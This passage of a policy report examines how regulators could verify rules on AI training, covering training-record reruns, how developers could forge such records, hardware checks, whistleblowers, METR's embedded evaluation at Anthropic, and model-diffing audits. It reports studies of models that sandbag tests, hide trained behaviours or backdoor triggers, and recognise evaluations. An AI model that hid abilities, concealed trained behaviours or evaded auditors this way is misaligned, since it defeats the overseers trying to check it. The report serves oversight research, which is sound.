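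Signed statements are much cheaper. Five or more employees from different divisions might periodically confirm that no forbidden research was under way or planned. US law already requires chief executives to certify company accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements expose almost no secrets and require no earlier record, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary. Registering research plans in advance would mostly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for a company that broke the rule to claim it had misunderstood.

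Scher is most concerned about a secret data centre, because most technical checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. He also warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive mechanisms for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

### Turning a rule into checkable claims

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that very different rules pose much the same problem. A checker has to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then test whether these comply with the rule. The first three rules in the table are adapted from their examples, and the last applies the same approach to written reasoning.

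| Rule | Claim to check |
|---|---|
| Disclose a model's training compute | The model's design and the quantity of training data imply the stated figure |
| Stop developing a model that poses unmanageable risks | No newer, stronger model has that model in its training history |
| Limit military specialisation | The training data contains no more weapons data than the rule allows |
| Do not score written reasoning | The scoring code never receives the chain of thought |

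Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks. For the computing that a developer declares, the checks are whether the models and their outputs came from the stated data and code, and whether those have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they are whether known data centres did any extra work, and whether hidden data centres exist. A developer that passes all four checks cannot have broken the rule with a large amount of computing.

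A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. If three of the four checks had a 90% chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 30% chance, a developer that could cheat in any of these ways would face only a 30% risk of being caught. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers", each covering all four parts. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

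The technical layers are meant for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. These layers might be enough to verify a rule that applied to 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that applied to all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, 30 times what Olmo's reinforcement learning used. Commercial laboratories use far more computing for that stage, but a short fine-tuning run could still go undetected.

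### Rerunning part of the training

The most direct way to test a training record is to repeat some of the work. A checker can do this without repeating the whole run:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. It also saves the data, code, settings and random numbers for each segment.
2. The developer sends the checker a cryptographic hash of every file, which fixes the record.
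3. The checker then chooses some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a secure cluster that both sides trust, and the checker confirms that they match the hashes.
5. Starting from the checkpoint at the beginning of a segment, the checker runs the recorded code on the recorded data. It compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.
6. The checker examines the code and data for anything the rule forbids.

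Reading the code matters as much as repeating the calculation. If a developer used a forbidden scoring method and recorded it honestly, the rerun would reproduce the model's weights exactly, so the match alone would not reveal the violation.

Even if no one cheats, a rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. A chip that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. The checker must either tolerate small differences or require the developer to fix the order of every calculation, which can slow training.

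Now suppose that 2% of the segments contain a violation and the checker reruns 100. Each rerun has a 98% chance of landing on an innocent segment, so

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The calculation assumes that the checker chooses segments at random after the developer has committed to the record, that the run has far more than 100 segments, and that examining a bad segment always exposes the violation. If the checker recognised only half of the bad segments, the chance of detection would drop to 63%. Violations that affect fewer segments are also much harder to find.

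| Share of segments with a violation | Chance of catching one with 100 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If Olmo's developers had divided pretraining into 10,000 equal segments, 100 reruns would have taken 1% of the original chip time, or about 10,500 GPU-hours. The 2,995 reruns needed to catch the rarest violation in the table would have taken 30%. Random checks are therefore better at detecting a method that a developer uses throughout training than at detecting brief fine-tuning. A checker could partly compensate by always rerunning the last few segments and any in which the weights changed unusually fast.

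Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model's attempts involve chance and may depend on outside software. The developer would have to save every attempt and its score. The checker could then repeat the scoring and weight updates, and test separately whether the recorded model could have produced the attempts. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make a model's output repeatable, which would help with that test.

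Rerunning a segment of training can reveal a false account of its data, code or settings, but not training that the developer left out of the record. The checker needs the developer's checkpoints from the run, and must work on a secure cluster because rerunning exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, including its weights. The checker does not need a common scale, because it compares each developer's training only with that developer's account of it.

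### How a developer could forge the record

The idea of rerunning segments began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In 2021, researchers proposed "proof of learning", which would let a developer show that it had trained a model somebody else claimed. The developer would keep a series of checkpoints, and a checker would repeat some of the training steps between them. A thief who had only the finished model would supposedly have to spend about as much to fake a convincing record as to train a new model.

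Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training record with less computation. A forger could start from the finished model and invent a chain of earlier checkpoints, spaced closely enough for each step to fall within the permitted error. The forger could also adjust the data so that a short rerun ended near the desired weights. Every segment the checker examined might look right, even though the recorded training had never happened.

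A developer could also present a true but misleading record. If the developer had secretly trained the model before the first checkpoint, every later segment would still rerun correctly. Similarly, the training text might come from a stronger, undisclosed model.

Newer proposals therefore require the developer to start from random weights that the checker can reproduce, and to commit to the data and its order before training. The checker also tests the data and code for signs of manipulation, and compares the declared work with measurements from the data centre. These defences are still incomplete. Scher mentions a 2023 method for verifying that a developer trained a model on particular data, but thinks it needs more research before inspectors can use it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool a rerun is an open problem. The real chance of detecting a skilled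 forger could be well below 87%.

### Sensors, taps and rules built into chips

Technical layers can look for computing that the developer left out of its record. The table compares the three that Baker and colleagues describe.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Secrets at risk | What it needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Software and data that differ from what the developer declared | Work on other chips, or on chips with a hidden flaw | Potentially everything the chip processes | Declared or approved software |
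| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Work that stays inside one chip | Parts of the model, data and code | A declaration of what the cluster did |
| Power meters and other sensors | Large amounts of extra work | Small jobs within the margin of error | Little from the readings, but much from the reruns that accompany them | Declared work and an estimate of the power it should use |

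A data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If sensors can measure that total only to within 5%, about 1.1 million chip-hours could go unnoticed, which is slightly more than Olmo's pretraining took. But engineers could add sensors and some kinds of tap to existing chips, whereas a system that relied on features inside chips might require replacing the insecure ones.

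Chips could also enforce a rule directly, by blocking any model that is not on an approved list or by shutting down when a digital permit expires. Scher compares the approved list to digital rights management, a technology with a poor record of preventing unauthorised copying of films and software. The power to block other people's chips is also easy to abuse, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

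Hardware is best suited to checking simple rules. A chip could count operations towards a compute cap or compare a program with an approved version. It could not detect whether permitted reinforcement learning software was teaching a model to write better essays or to break into computers. Somebody would have to examine the tasks and the scoring to find that out. Baker and colleagues also expect that developers can get round all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

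### Whistleblowers and interviews

An engineer who helped build a forbidden training method can report it without any new technology. Whistleblowers can also reveal things that sensors at known data centres would not detect, such as a secret cluster or an instruction to falsify records. They don't need an earlier model for comparison unless the rule depends on how much a model has changed.

Scher suggests copying the US programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that regulators collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme also lets informants stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation. For secret government projects, countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A whistleblower could expose many secrets, so Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential reports to the checking body instead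 of public leaks.

This method depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Large training runs involve many staff, but only a few people might know about one change to the scoring software. As AI agents write more of the code, even fewer people may understand what it does.

Interviews have similar strengths and weaknesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question facility staff, and contradictory answers can show inspectors where to look next. But honest people can report only what they know. The OpenAI managers who dealt with the July outage, for example, could not have told an interviewer about the agents' message board.

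### Placing evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can both examine records and watch the work that produces them. This has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. At an AI company, evaluators could check that the training code matched the version under review, read a sample of what the scoring software received, and question the engineers responsible.

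Outside evaluators could also miss a lot. Anthropic has given six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but about 30,000 AI agents run at any one time on its busiest internal platform. With 5,000 agents for each evaluator, they would have to rely on samples and automated tools. A company determined to hide something could also keep it on a system that evaluators did not know about.

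Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies' main worry was that evaluators might take confidential information to rivals. One proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Such a ban would make it harder for any one person to judge whether a common rule meant the same thing at both companies.

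The demands for control contrasted with the companies' public statements. In September, Amodei had called for evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence a few days later. According to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said its standard practice was to remove confidential information.

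On 15 October Anthropic announced new access for METR, whose six evaluators received company computers and office space and can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it agreed with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

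So far METR is the only organisation at the highest of three levels of access. Organisations at the middle level get less information but can also publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them. METR worked under weaker terms for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

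### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most extensive outside examination of a company's training so far began before the new terms existed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the change was due to AI, and what might limit further acceleration.

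According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material METR could examine included test scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers often met with METR and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project.

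METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on the company's capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

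With inside access, METR reached a higher estimate than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier, because METR's included newer models that the company had not released. In a companion review, METR compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

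The comparison required Anthropic's earlier test results. The result also depends on the period used as a baseline, and METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 25% higher, the 1.9-fold increase would shrink to about 1.5-fold. A law that limited acceleration would have to specify the comparison period in advance.

The assessment shows that outsiders can examine sensitive training data for months without publishing the details a company wants to protect. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a company trying to deceive them, because METR was measuring speed, not looking for forbidden methods, and Anthropic supplied much of the data.

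Readers also have to take a great deal on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and indicate which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

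Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. As ETV Bharat reported, he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against giving them to a regulator in confidence. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and supports a subpoena to get it.

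A company can threaten an evaluator's independence even without formal control over the text. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies provide access to models and computing, and a company can choose another evaluator next time. Reuters also reported that the investigation of OpenAI's July incident took six days instead of the planned two because the investigators found gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

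Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for much of this checking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. These gaps are a serious problem for a rule that depends on a safety case, but less so for a rule on training methods, because an evaluator doesn't have to judge how dangerous a model is to check, for instance, whether a training run exceeded its planned length.

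## Comparing a changed model with its reference version

Checks on training records start from the developer's own account, but reviewers who have copies of a model from before and after a change can look for the differences themselves. They can give both copies the same prompts, compare the numbers each computes internally, or test whether one was derived from the other. Most experiments with these methods use fairly small models that researchers altered on purpose, so that they know what an auditor should find.

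### Running both models on the same prompts

The simplest comparison needs only the ability to send prompts to both versions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automated it as follows:

1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, ask a third language model how the two answers differ.
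3. Group similar differences together.
4. Ask a language model to summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".
5. Test every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judging model records how often the difference appears and whether it points to the right version.

A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found several undocumented changes. A direct count confirmed one of them. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of a preview version's.

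They also tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method identified the harmful advice, although it appeared in response to only 3.4% of the 500 test prompts. But the method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. It detected shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects, but missed the assumption because the model's answers to those prompts never stated it.

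If reviewers can see the probabilities that each model gives to possible next tokens, they can exaggerate rare differences to make them easier to spot. Suppose the original model gives a certain word a probability of 0.1% and the changed model gives it 1%. Applying the same tenfold increase again makes the word appear in about 10% of samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) works in the opposite direction, extrapolating from the fine-tuned model back past the original, to estimate how often the fine-tuned model still fails in ways that its training made rare.

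### Reading differences in activations

A hidden assumption that never appears in a model's answers may still be visible inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers often call the comparison of two models' internals model diffing, though some use the term for any systematic comparison of models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a simple subtraction can reveal:

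1. Run the original and the changed model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer, subtract the original's from the changed model's, and average the result over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into the tokens it most resembles. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and "masterful".
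4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the changed model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. Its answers then start to resemble the fine-tuning data. One model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and when the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. With the activation results and five prompts of its own, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%. The first agent got specific details largely right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second. Both agents could prompt the original model as well as the changed one, so the experiment measures the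 value of reading activations, not of having the original.

These models were unusually easy to interpret because each was fine-tuned on examples that shared one subject or purpose. Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted and carried that subject into unrelated text. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. With equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer's normal post-training is much more like these harder cases.

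The researchers repeated some of the tests using the base model from before chat training as the reference version. This made the total change much larger, but the agent did about as well as before. A narrow change can therefore remain visible even when the only available reference version is more than one training stage old.

### Comparing scores for words the model never writes

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a way to detect weaker traces without looking at activations. They use the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. For each possible token, they calculate

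difference = score in the changed model − score in the original

They do this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and find the tokens that appear on the most lists. A model fine-tuned on baking may raise the score of "cake" in a text about football. It would still be very unlikely to write the word there, so someone who read only its answers would not notice the change.

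This method found more relevant tokens than Minder's at every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data the researchers tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. They also applied it to a version of Llama with 70 billion weights that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, which matched the belief that scoring systems give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. On text in Spanish or several languages, the method found words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

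The tokens are only clues, since a reviewer who sees "chocolate" still does not know what the model believes about chocolate. The method also requires both versions to use the same tokenizer, which a developer may change when it trains a new model from scratch.

### Diffing with learned features

Individual activations are hard to interpret because many concepts overlap in the same numbers. A crosscoder is a separate neural network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one dictionary of "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a single concept. Researchers then calculate how far each feature belongs to one model:

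share belonging to model A = strength in A / (strength in A + strength in B)

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the changed model does. If a feature has a strength of 0.9 in the changed model and 0.1 in the original, its share is 0.9, and a reviewer would want to find out what the feature represents.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because they learn mostly what the models have in common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that focuses on what changed. In 10 altered models, each with 1 to 9 billion weights, this version found features that caused the new behaviours. It did better than other methods based on learned features but only matched simpler methods that don't use them.

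The stronger argument for crosscoders is that they can compare models with different designs, which matters for reference versions because a developer's next frontier model may be a new design rather than a modification of the last one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion weights each, using 100 million pairs of activations. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model and found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Adjusting the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. But in a simulation where the researchers knew the true differences, reserving part of the dictionary usually increased both correct findings and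 false alarms.

Reviewers can also ask about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Given the difference in activations between an original model and a version fine-tuned on bad advice, an oracle identified the kind of advice about as well as Minder's method, which needs more adjustment for each model. The oracles also did better than earlier internal methods at revealing which gender a Gemma model assumed its user was, the kind of assumption that Kempf and colleagues' comparison had missed. In the gender test, the oracle examined only the changed model, and the researchers already knew what to ask.

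### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer might describe a modified model as entirely new, perhaps to escape a legal threshold for modifications. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of descent that uses only the models' outputs:

1. Send a varied set of random prompts to the original, the suspect model and several unrelated control models.
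2. Count how often the suspect's output matches the original's.
3. Count how often each control model's output matches the original's.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether the suspect agrees with the original more than an unrelated model would.

Suppose unrelated control models match the original on 20 to 30% of 1,000 prompts. A suspect that matches on 55% probably descends from the original, while one that matches on 29% could be unrelated. The controls are necessary because no fixed percentage proves descent. Heavy fine-tuning can make a descendant match the original less often, so a low score does not rule out descent. A high score may also be ambiguous, since a model distilled from the original could learn to give similar answers without inheriting its weights.

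If the two models have the same design, reviewers who have both sets of weights can settle most of these cases by subtracting one set from the other. Separate training runs normally start from different random numbers, so billions of their weights would be very unlikely to nearly match by chance. The match can be extremely close after reinforcement learning, which left more than 93% of the weights unchanged in *PRISM* (2026). Midtraining in the same paper changed more than 90% of them by more than a small threshold. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gradually changes more weights as it continues.

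Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores while leaving most of its weights almost unchanged, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much more capable the model has become. It is more useful for checking a developer's account of how it trained the model. If a company reported only a short period of reinforcement learning but nearly every weight had changed substantially, reviewers would have good reason to ask whether it had also done other training.

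Weight differences can also point to specific new behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the main directions of change in the weights to detect when a fine-tuned model is acting on something it learned in fine-tuning. In models with hidden triggers, it detected a median of 100% of trigger uses. But harmless training choices can cause false alarms in such methods. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a screen for hidden triggers wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used smaller training adjustments than usual. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms.

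### How much the original helps an auditor

Researchers could measure how much a reference version helps by having the same auditors examine the same altered models with and without the originals. Minder's and Kocher's experiments don't do this, since all their agents could question the original. Four other studies provide partial evidence, but none makes the full comparison.

The closest study is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026). Their method briefly trains a model to show a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it more easily. The researchers built five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and a matching control without that behaviour for each model. They could tell each model from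 its control in all five cases. Without the controls, they compared how readily each model learned all five behaviours, and the model's own hidden behaviour stood out in four of the five cases.

That is a small advantage for having a comparison model, and it is uncertain because the two tests used different measures and the controls were specially trained models rather than the originals. The method also distinguished seven other altered models from their original, Qwen3-14B, but the researchers had selected those seven partly because they showed their hidden behaviours clearly. In every case, the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour before starting.

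Auditors can do badly when they can't compare a changed model with its original. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities during tests. A second team had to find those two. The rules barred the auditors from working out which models the five came from, because they could then have compared the scores of each model and its original. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly, and the only model they had declared fit to deploy was one of the two deceptive ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

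The rules of the game suggest that the originals would have helped a great deal. A harmless model could score at most 5 percentage points below its original on any test, while a deceptive one had to score at least 10 points below its true ability on at least one. If the deceptive models' true abilities were close to those of their originals, comparing the scores would probably have identified both. This comparison works only because the researchers taught the models to hide their abilities after the originals existed. If a reference version already hid the same ability, its scores would be low too, and reviewers would see no drop.

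*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of results for auditors who examine only the changed model. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country, and taught them not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. These figures are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses per attempt. The original Llama model is public, so researchers could rerun the investigations with access to it and measure how much that access helps.

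Having the original model may help very little if the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an AI auditor could recognise customers who fine-tune a company's model for harmful purposes. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows how many harmful cases the auditor detected with false alarms in 1% of harmless cases.

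| What the auditor could use | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the original and the changed model | 1.4% |
| A standard test for harmful answers | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data and conversations with both models | 20.3% |
| The data, both models and a test the auditor could adapt | 47.7% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

Many of the harmful models behaved normally unless prompted in a particular way, so conversations with both versions revealed almost nothing. The auditor learned from the training data how to prompt them, and could then confirm that the changed model complied with a request that the original did not. The exact detection rates depend heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% limit allows one false alarm. One set of tools detected 4.2% of harmful cases at that limit, but 59.5% when the researchers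 allowed five false alarms. Still, the results are a strong reason to keep the training data with the reference version, as well as the weights.

### Using these comparisons on frontier models

Frontier post-training is much broader than the changes in most of these experiments, so comparing a model before and after a large run would reveal many real differences in coding, tool use, tone and length. A reviewer would have to pick out the few that matter for safety. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare base models with versions trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and found that features specific to one version were rare. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, which differ only by extra reinforcement learning, would make a more realistic test of these methods.

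Harmless differences between two models can easily hide an important one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists the results of one automated search, which included briefer answers, more blanks for the user to fill in, and a threatening quotation that appeared in only one model's output. Even the quotation might be a chance result. To account for chance, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats the same post-training with different random seeds and counts a change from the original model only if it is larger than the variation between the repeated runs. Repeating the training is affordable for a small model but would be very expensive for a frontier model.

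Some differences come from outside the model. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared a Gemma model with a version modified to remove its refusals. After finding that the two came with different prompt templates, the study discarded the modified version's results and collected them again with the original template. Reviewers should check that both versions receive the same tokens, which is another reason to record the surrounding software.

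A new version may also look safer than its reference version only because it is better at recognising tests. Reading activations on ordinary web text partly avoids this problem because the text contains no test to recognise. Researchers can also use diffing to look for test recognition itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour that depends on recognising a test emerged during training.

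Finally, a difference between two models shows that something changed, but not which training method caused it. A sudden improvement at breaking into computers could come from reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, imitation of a stronger model, or a large collection of security research in the training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that it is hard even to attribute a feature in a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to trace changes in behaviour to individual training examples, but investigators need access to those examples.

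## Which rules need a shared baseline and which do not

A limit that compares a model with an earlier version can't take effect unless someone has kept that version, and a limit that compares two companies can't take effect until both accept the same test. A ban on a named method or a fixed cap on compute requires neither, so a checker can enforce it even against a company that has trained only one model.

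### Bans and fixed caps

To enforce a ban on a named method, such as scoring written reasoning, a checker needs a definition of the method and access to the training code and data. It doesn't matter what the company did with its previous models.

A limit that needs no baseline can still be hard to define. Scher suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code, so that the model is less useful for AI research. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, including 450 billion from program files and 200 billion from web pages that mix code with explanation. Code makes up 4.5% of the data if only program files count, but 6.5% if the mixed pages count too. Negotiators would have to decide in advance what to count as code, and an earlier model would not help them. A ban on all "new" methods does need a baseline, because the checker needs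 a dated list of the old ones.

A fixed cap on compute needs a unit, rules about what to count, and a reliable log. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP breaks it, regardless of how much compute the developer's last model used. Only a cap that refers to the past, like Westover's 10% limit, needs a record of the past, and even that cap doesn't require keeping a copy of any model.

Choosing a compute threshold is harder than enforcing one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers' legal duties to 10^25 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. A checker can tell whether a training run crossed the current or the proposed threshold without knowing how capable the model is. But legislators need some measure of capability to notice that a threshold no longer covers the strongest models. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a limit and enforcing it as separate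 problems, since proof that a developer stayed below a compute limit does not show that the limit prevents the harm it was meant to prevent.

### A ceiling for every developer

A capability ceiling doesn't depend on a company's history either, because a start-up could break it with its first model. But the checker needs a test that, under the same conditions, gives equally capable models from different companies the same result within an agreed margin of error. The published loss curves don't provide such a test because each company measured its models on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes.

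A ceiling on one dangerous ability requires less agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that stops a training run once the model's ability to attack computers reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. Developers would all have to accept that benchmark, but they wouldn't have to decide how much hacking should count relative to biology or mathematics.

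Even with a perfect common scale, a capability ceiling could not be fully enforced, because a test shows only that a model can do at least a certain amount. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A score above the ceiling is therefore good evidence of a violation, but a score below it is weaker evidence of compliance.

### Limits on change

A limit on the rate of improvement compares a developer's new model with one of its earlier models, so the checker needs a dated reference version and must measure both models the same way. The choice of reference version can decide whether the developer has exceeded the limit. Suppose a law allowed a company to improve by five points on Anthropic's capability index before stopping for a review. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3, according to 机器之心, which also gives the earlier scores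 in this table.

| Reference version | Its score | Gain by November | Under a five-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, August | 175.8 | 10.5 | Breaks the rule |
| Fable 5.2, strongest public model | 179.4 | 6.9 | Breaks the rule |
| Unreleased model, September | 181.8 | 4.5 | Complies |

Anthropic would want the September model as its reference version, while a regulator that knew only about public models would use Fable 5.2. The law would have to specify the version, or a rule for choosing it, before anyone knew the scores.

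Measurement error is also a bigger problem for a rate limit than for a ceiling that a model has clearly passed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score on the public capability index a range almost seven points wide. If Anthropic's index is about as imprecise, a five-point allowance would be smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Giving both versions the same questions would help, because subtracting one score from the other removes errors that affect both equally.

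Nobody has a convincing way to choose the allowance. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes people can stay in control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor and contain others. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* points out that this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one.

Sometimes the missing baseline is a company's original plan rather than a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule for the pretraining run that Anthropic says it postponed. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even a verified date would not show how much progress the delay prevented. Amodei has acknowledged that smaller experiments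 continued and would make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A regulator that wanted to credit companies for delays would need them to file their plans in advance. A fixed wait after training ends is easier to check, because it starts from an event that an embedded evaluator can record.

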